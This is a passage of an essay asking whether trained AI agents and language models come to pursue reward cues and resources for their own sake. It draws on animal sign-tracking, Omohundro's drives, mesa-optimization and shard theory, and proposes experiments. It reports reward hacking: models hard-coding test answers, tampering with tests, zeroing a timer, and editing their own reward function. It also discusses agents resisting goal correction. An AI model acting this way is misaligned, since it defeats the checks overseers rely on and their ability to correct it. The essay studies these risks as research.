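Another objection is that many agents have no value estimates to use once training ends. In the actor-critic method that trained the CoinRun agent, the critic's estimates determine how much to strengthen each action, and the finished agent can run without the critic. Some methods have no learned critic and instead compare the reward from each attempt with the average reward from several attempts. If a deployed agent without a critic is drawn to a key, the reason can't be that it looks up the key's value.

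The agent can still tend to fetch keys, because the training that strengthened key-fetching changed the actor. However, this is a tendency to act in a certain way, and it need not lead the agent towards whatever the critic valued. The CoinRun actor ran straight through the spot that its critic rated highest. Anyone who argues from dopamine and lever values to such an agent has to explain how the value gets from the critic into the actor's choices.

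Language models complicate the evolutionary objection. Before any reward training, they learn from a vast amount of human writing, in which people pursue money, marks and approval. A model could acquire approach tendencies from this writing that reward training then strengthens, much as an animal starts with inborn ones. The idea is plausible, but it implies that the attraction to reward cues comes from human text rather than from a way of learning values that models share with animals.

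### Byrnes on brain-like learners

The second premise is true almost by construction for a system designed like a brain, and Byrnes has worked out what would follow. In his model, a learning part of the brain builds a picture of the world, and a fixed part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, supplies the inborn reactions. When something turns out better than the brain predicted, the brain credits whatever thought is active at that moment, which makes that thought more attractive.

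Byrnes gives the example of a new smartphone. At first he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter, and the thought of doing so appealed to him only because of the Twitter part. After enough repetitions, reaching for the phone had become attractive by itself, and he found himself doing it without knowing why. He concludes that there is no basic distinction in the brain between things valued as means and things valued as ends, and that both are just thoughts with a high value attached.

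That is close to the conclusion of the whole argument, and it includes a mechanism. The evidence is weaker than that from rats because it rests largely on introspection, and habit would explain the phone's appeal equally well. Byrnes does not think that artificial systems must share the trait. He speculates that one could record why each concept became attractive, so that an engineer could trace the phone's appeal back to Twitter.

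### Resources, and the planner's reason to want them

The third premise should require that a state make reward more likely, not just come before it. A light that comes before grain does not attract pigeons if grain is equally likely without it. Similarly, if an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks whether or not it holds spare fuel, acquiring the fuel produces no prediction error to strengthen that behavior. If fuel raises its chance of success from 60% to 90%, acquiring it produces an error of about 0.3.

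Holding resources often raises an agent's chance of success, but so do many other states, such as having a clear view or having just passed a check. Holding resources is also an abstract state, not a physical object like a lever. An agent that learned to be attracted to keys would extend that attraction to fuel or money only if it represented them as alike. A language model probably does, but an agent trained only on mazes probably doesn't, so we could infer little from its attraction to keys about how it would treat a bank account.

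*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives an older and simpler reason to expect agents to gather resources. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. More resources help a system pursue almost any goal, and the system will fail at that goal if someone destroys it or changes its goals. A capable planner therefore has reasons to acquire resources, survive and keep its present goals, whatever they are.

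In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro considers a chess program that should sometimes play checkers instead. The program has to weigh the two games against each other and can express the weighting as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. For such a system, a resource is worth exactly what it contributes to the outcomes. If the resource stops contributing, a planner that knows this will not pursue it.

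Omohundro's "drives" are therefore almost the opposite of sign-tracking, despite the name, because expected gain explains them completely. They give the conclusion some support, because both accounts predict agents that collect resources. But a planner collects resources for what they will bring, and showing this requires no evidence from animals.

### Selection for a proxy

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask what happens if training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, one that searches for ways to achieve some objective of its own. They call this mesa-optimization. The model's objective may differ from the training objective. A model is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the designers' on the training tasks but favors different behavior on other tasks.

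This account also explains how an agent could come to pursue proxies, without drawing on animal learning. Training keeps whatever earns reward, and an optimizer that pursues keys earns plenty of reward as long as every key opens a chest. An agent with that objective would pursue keys flexibly and for their own sake, and stored values like a rat's would not be enough to produce this. But the account applies only if training has produced an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues say that not all machine learning systems are optimizers, and they devote much of the paper to the conditions that would make one more likely.

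In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to it, and that nothing in this process makes the agent care about the reward itself. If an agent gets reward for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favours reaching red things just as much as it favours getting reward. He expected agents to end up pursuing something that had accompanied reward in the past.

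He and Quintin Pope applied the same idea to people in what they call shard theory. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a later assessment, recounts their example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby gets juice by grabbing the pouch, moving around to find it and working out where it might be, so each of these behaviors becomes more likely. In shard theory, human values are collections of such tendencies, each active in particular situations.

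Of the positions described here, shard theory gives the argument its best chance of applying to ordinary deep learning. It doesn't require a critic at deployment or an inborn attraction to cues. On this theory, an agent can learn to take any step that regularly comes before reward, including picking up a resource, without calculating the benefit. But each tendency depends on its situation, so the theory predicts an attraction to resources in circumstances that resemble training, and doesn't obviously predict a general appetite for them.

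Some critics question the use of human evidence here because brains contain much besides a process that reinforces rewarded behaviour, and some human motives, such as the fear of death or the wish for one's children to succeed, don't look like products of that process. The criticism applies equally to rats. Other critics accept that agents may at first learn to pursue the task. But they argue that a system that understands its training well would get more reward by aiming at reward wherever task and reward differ, so further training would push it towards aiming at reward.

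### Turner's revision and the replies

In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner responds to people who took cheating by recent language models as proof that reward is what models optimize. He says a model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended solution, while a model that tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it, is optimizing reward. He thinks researchers have seen a great deal of the first behaviour and almost none of the second.

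His main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is evidence against a strong attraction to the reward signal, but it doesn't show whether Claude is attracted to states that come before reward, such as a passed test.

Turner has also withdrawn his argument that an agent must learn its main goals early in reward training, before it knows what reward is. Language models already have a concept of reward when that training begins, so it can strengthen thoughts about reward. Their earlier training data may also have included claims that clever AI systems always seek reward, and they may imitate that behavior. For these reasons, he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reward training will not produce it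 spontaneously.

Several people who replied thought his distinction mattered less than he thought. One suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 really do "want" to "solve the task", where solving includes tampering with the tests, and will do so in new ways that training never rewarded. Another recalled a model that had to make a program run fast and changed the timer to always show zero seconds. It is unclear whether the timer is part of the reward calculation or only an input to it.

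The first reply is more interesting for the argument from animal cues. If a model finds new ways to make a task count as solved, it is pursuing a state that regularly came just before reward, and a fixed habit doesn't explain why it finds new ways. It is still unclear whether the model would keep pursuing that state if it knew the state no longer led to reward.

### After the link to reward has gone

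In animals, the fourth premise holds only for a while, since sign-tracking fades once the food stops. Artificial learners should do the same if their training continues. The simple learner overvalued the key at 0.45, but each time the key brought no reward, a negative error would lower that value, until it reached zero.

A pull toward a state would last under continued learning only if the state became a reward in its own right. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that people and animals acquire some of their rewards this way. He examines conditioned reinforcement, through direct experience or watching others, and imitation of what others pursue.

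Suppose a state has a value of 0.8, and each visit without outside reward still yields an internal reward equal to a fixed share of the state's current value. Suppose also that the learner corrects a tenth of each error.

| Share that acts as reward | Value after 20 visits | Value after 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The pull never fades only if the share is 100%, as in Allport's example of the banker who longs for the sea. In standard reinforcement learning the share is zero, because the reward comes from the environment or the training program and the agent's own estimates don't affect it. The case is less clear when the reward comes from a second trained network, such as one that imitates human ratings. That network may reward features that only accompanied good answers, and then the agent receives actual reward for the proxy.

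Most deployed agents, however, don't keep training. If an agent's weights are fixed, fetching a useless key a thousand times won't change how disposed it is to fetch the next one. The premise is then true, but only because nothing the agent learned can change, whether useful or not. The persistence of the pull is therefore not remarkable, as it would be in a rat that kept pressing for years.

Even with fixed weights, a network with a memory, or a language model with a long record of events in its context, may change its behaviour within the task when keys no longer open anything. According to one reply to Turner, the first AI systems to match people may well keep learning after release. Further training could then correct a misplaced attraction to useless resources, provided that pursuing them reduces the agent's reward.

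A capable agent might also resist changes to its goals. Omohundro's planner protects its present goals, including any it acquired by accident, and Byrnes similarly warns that an agent may sabotage the process that updates its values. If cue learning had mistakenly led an agent to pursue resources as an end, the agent would then have a reason to prevent its own correction, and could use planning to do so. Rats do not do this, so the animal evidence cannot show how likely it is.

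### Wanting without known pleasure

Berridge and Robinson could separate "wanting" from liking because they had a measure of each. In an artificial agent, researchers can measure pursuit, but they have no measure with a known connection to pleasure.

The number called reward is a poor substitute for a measure of liking, because it is a training signal and is usually absent after the agent is released. An agent that pursues keys without getting reward for them shows wanting without reward. Calling this wanting without liking would assume that the agent found reward pleasant in the first place.

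Some philosophers think motivation can be understood without reference to pleasure. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx treats value as whatever quantity in a mind regulates motivation in proportion to its size. The example is Kurt, an imaginary man who does everything for the sake of holiness. The value he gives to holiness can explain all his behaviour, even if nothing in the world is holy. An agent could value keys in this sense, and saying so would describe how it makes choices without implying that it feels anything.

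Peter Carruthers goes further in *Liking versus Wanting*, a draft he has decided not to revise. He argues that what Berridge calls "wantings" are really goals or intentions, and that people commonly form new goals, pursued for their own sake, without anticipating any value from the result. If that is correct, an agent that isn't known to feel pleasure could still have such goals. But the comparison with rats also becomes less useful, because a goal in this sense is more than an attraction to a lever, and we would have to show that the agent has such a goal.

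A modest sense of "wanting" is enough for the argument. It can mean that a state attracts the agent, that this attraction transfers to new actions, and that it does not depend on what the state currently brings, all of which experiments can test.

### Tests on trained agents

An omission test would address the first two premises together. A lamp lights up at one end of a room, and some steps later a reward appears at the other end, whatever the agent does. Once the agent reliably collects the reward, training continues, but touching the lamp now cancels the reward. A second lamp is followed by reward just as often, and the agent can touch it without losing the reward. The second lamp is needed for comparison because agents in training take random actions and will sometimes touch a lamp by accident.

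The experiment also needs an agent that is expected to fail, such as the rat model. Because that model assigns values to objects and weights them heavily, it should keep touching the first lamp and losing reward. If an ordinary network stops while the rat model continues, value learning by itself doesn't produce the pigeon's behaviour. If the ordinary network also settles into losing reward at a steady rate, the second premise has much more support than the simulations so far suggest. Researchers could run a version of the same test on a language model trained with reward, using a passed check in place of the lamp.

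In a devaluation test, red keys open chests of gold and blue keys open chests of silver. The experimenter then trains the agent in rooms without keys or chests, where silver lies in the open and reduces the agent's score. Finally, the experimenter fixes the weights, locks the chests permanently, and places both kinds of key in a maze. An agent that plans should ignore the blue keys. Before drawing any conclusion, the experimenter must check that the agent also avoids silver in the maze, because the studies of rats that fell ill in their home cages lacked the equivalent check.

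A purely model-free agent cannot connect blue keys with the new cost of silver, so it should keep fetching them simply because its values are out of date. This could easily be mistaken for evidence that the agent wants the keys themselves. The result becomes informative when the weights are unfrozen and the agent can learn again. If the blue keys then stop attracting the agent as quickly as other things it learned to value equally well, there is nothing special about them.

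With language models, the experimenter could also compare the effects of being told about a change in value and experiencing it. De Font Reaulx describes someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. Here a fact changes the value directly. Byrnes holds that hearsay does little to change the brain's stored estimates, which is why people get addicted by using cocaine and not by reading about it. Before meeting the blue keys, a model could either read that silver is now worthless or lose points by collecting it. If only losing points changed its behaviour, its attraction to the keys would look more like a rat's.

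A third experiment would test whether an agent will work for a key. A new button produces keys in a room with no chests, and the outside reward is always zero. An agent whose critic still values keys should learn to press the button, because each key produces a positive prediction error, and then stop as the value fades. An agent trained only on the total reward from each attempt would get no learning signal, because that total is always zero. The experiment would show directly whether the value estimate makes keys a conditioned reinforcer, and it would resemble the nose-poke test more closely than the maze experiments do.

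The explanations predict different results in these tests and in a simpler one, where a wall blocks the usual path to a useless key.

| Explanation | Touching the lamp cancels reward, learning on | Silver loses its value, weights fixed | Usual way to a key blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for expected gain | Stops | Ignores blue keys if it knows about the silver | Doesn't bother |
| Proxy pursued as a goal | Continues until training changes the goal | Still fetches blue keys | Finds another way |
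| Habit | Fades with training | Still fetches blue keys | Repeats the old movements |
| Built-in approach to cues | Settles at a steady loss | Depends on what the bias responds to | Approaches keys it can see |

The third premise needs its own experiment, because an agent can be drawn to keys without being drawn to resources in general. One group of agents could train on many tasks where a resource such as keys, fuel or coins raises the chance of success. A second group would see the same resources equally often, but in tasks where the resources don't affect success. Both groups would then encounter an unfamiliar resource that is useless from the start. If the first group collects more of it than the second, and keeps doing so by new routes when the old ones are blocked, its training has produced something broader than a set of separate habits.
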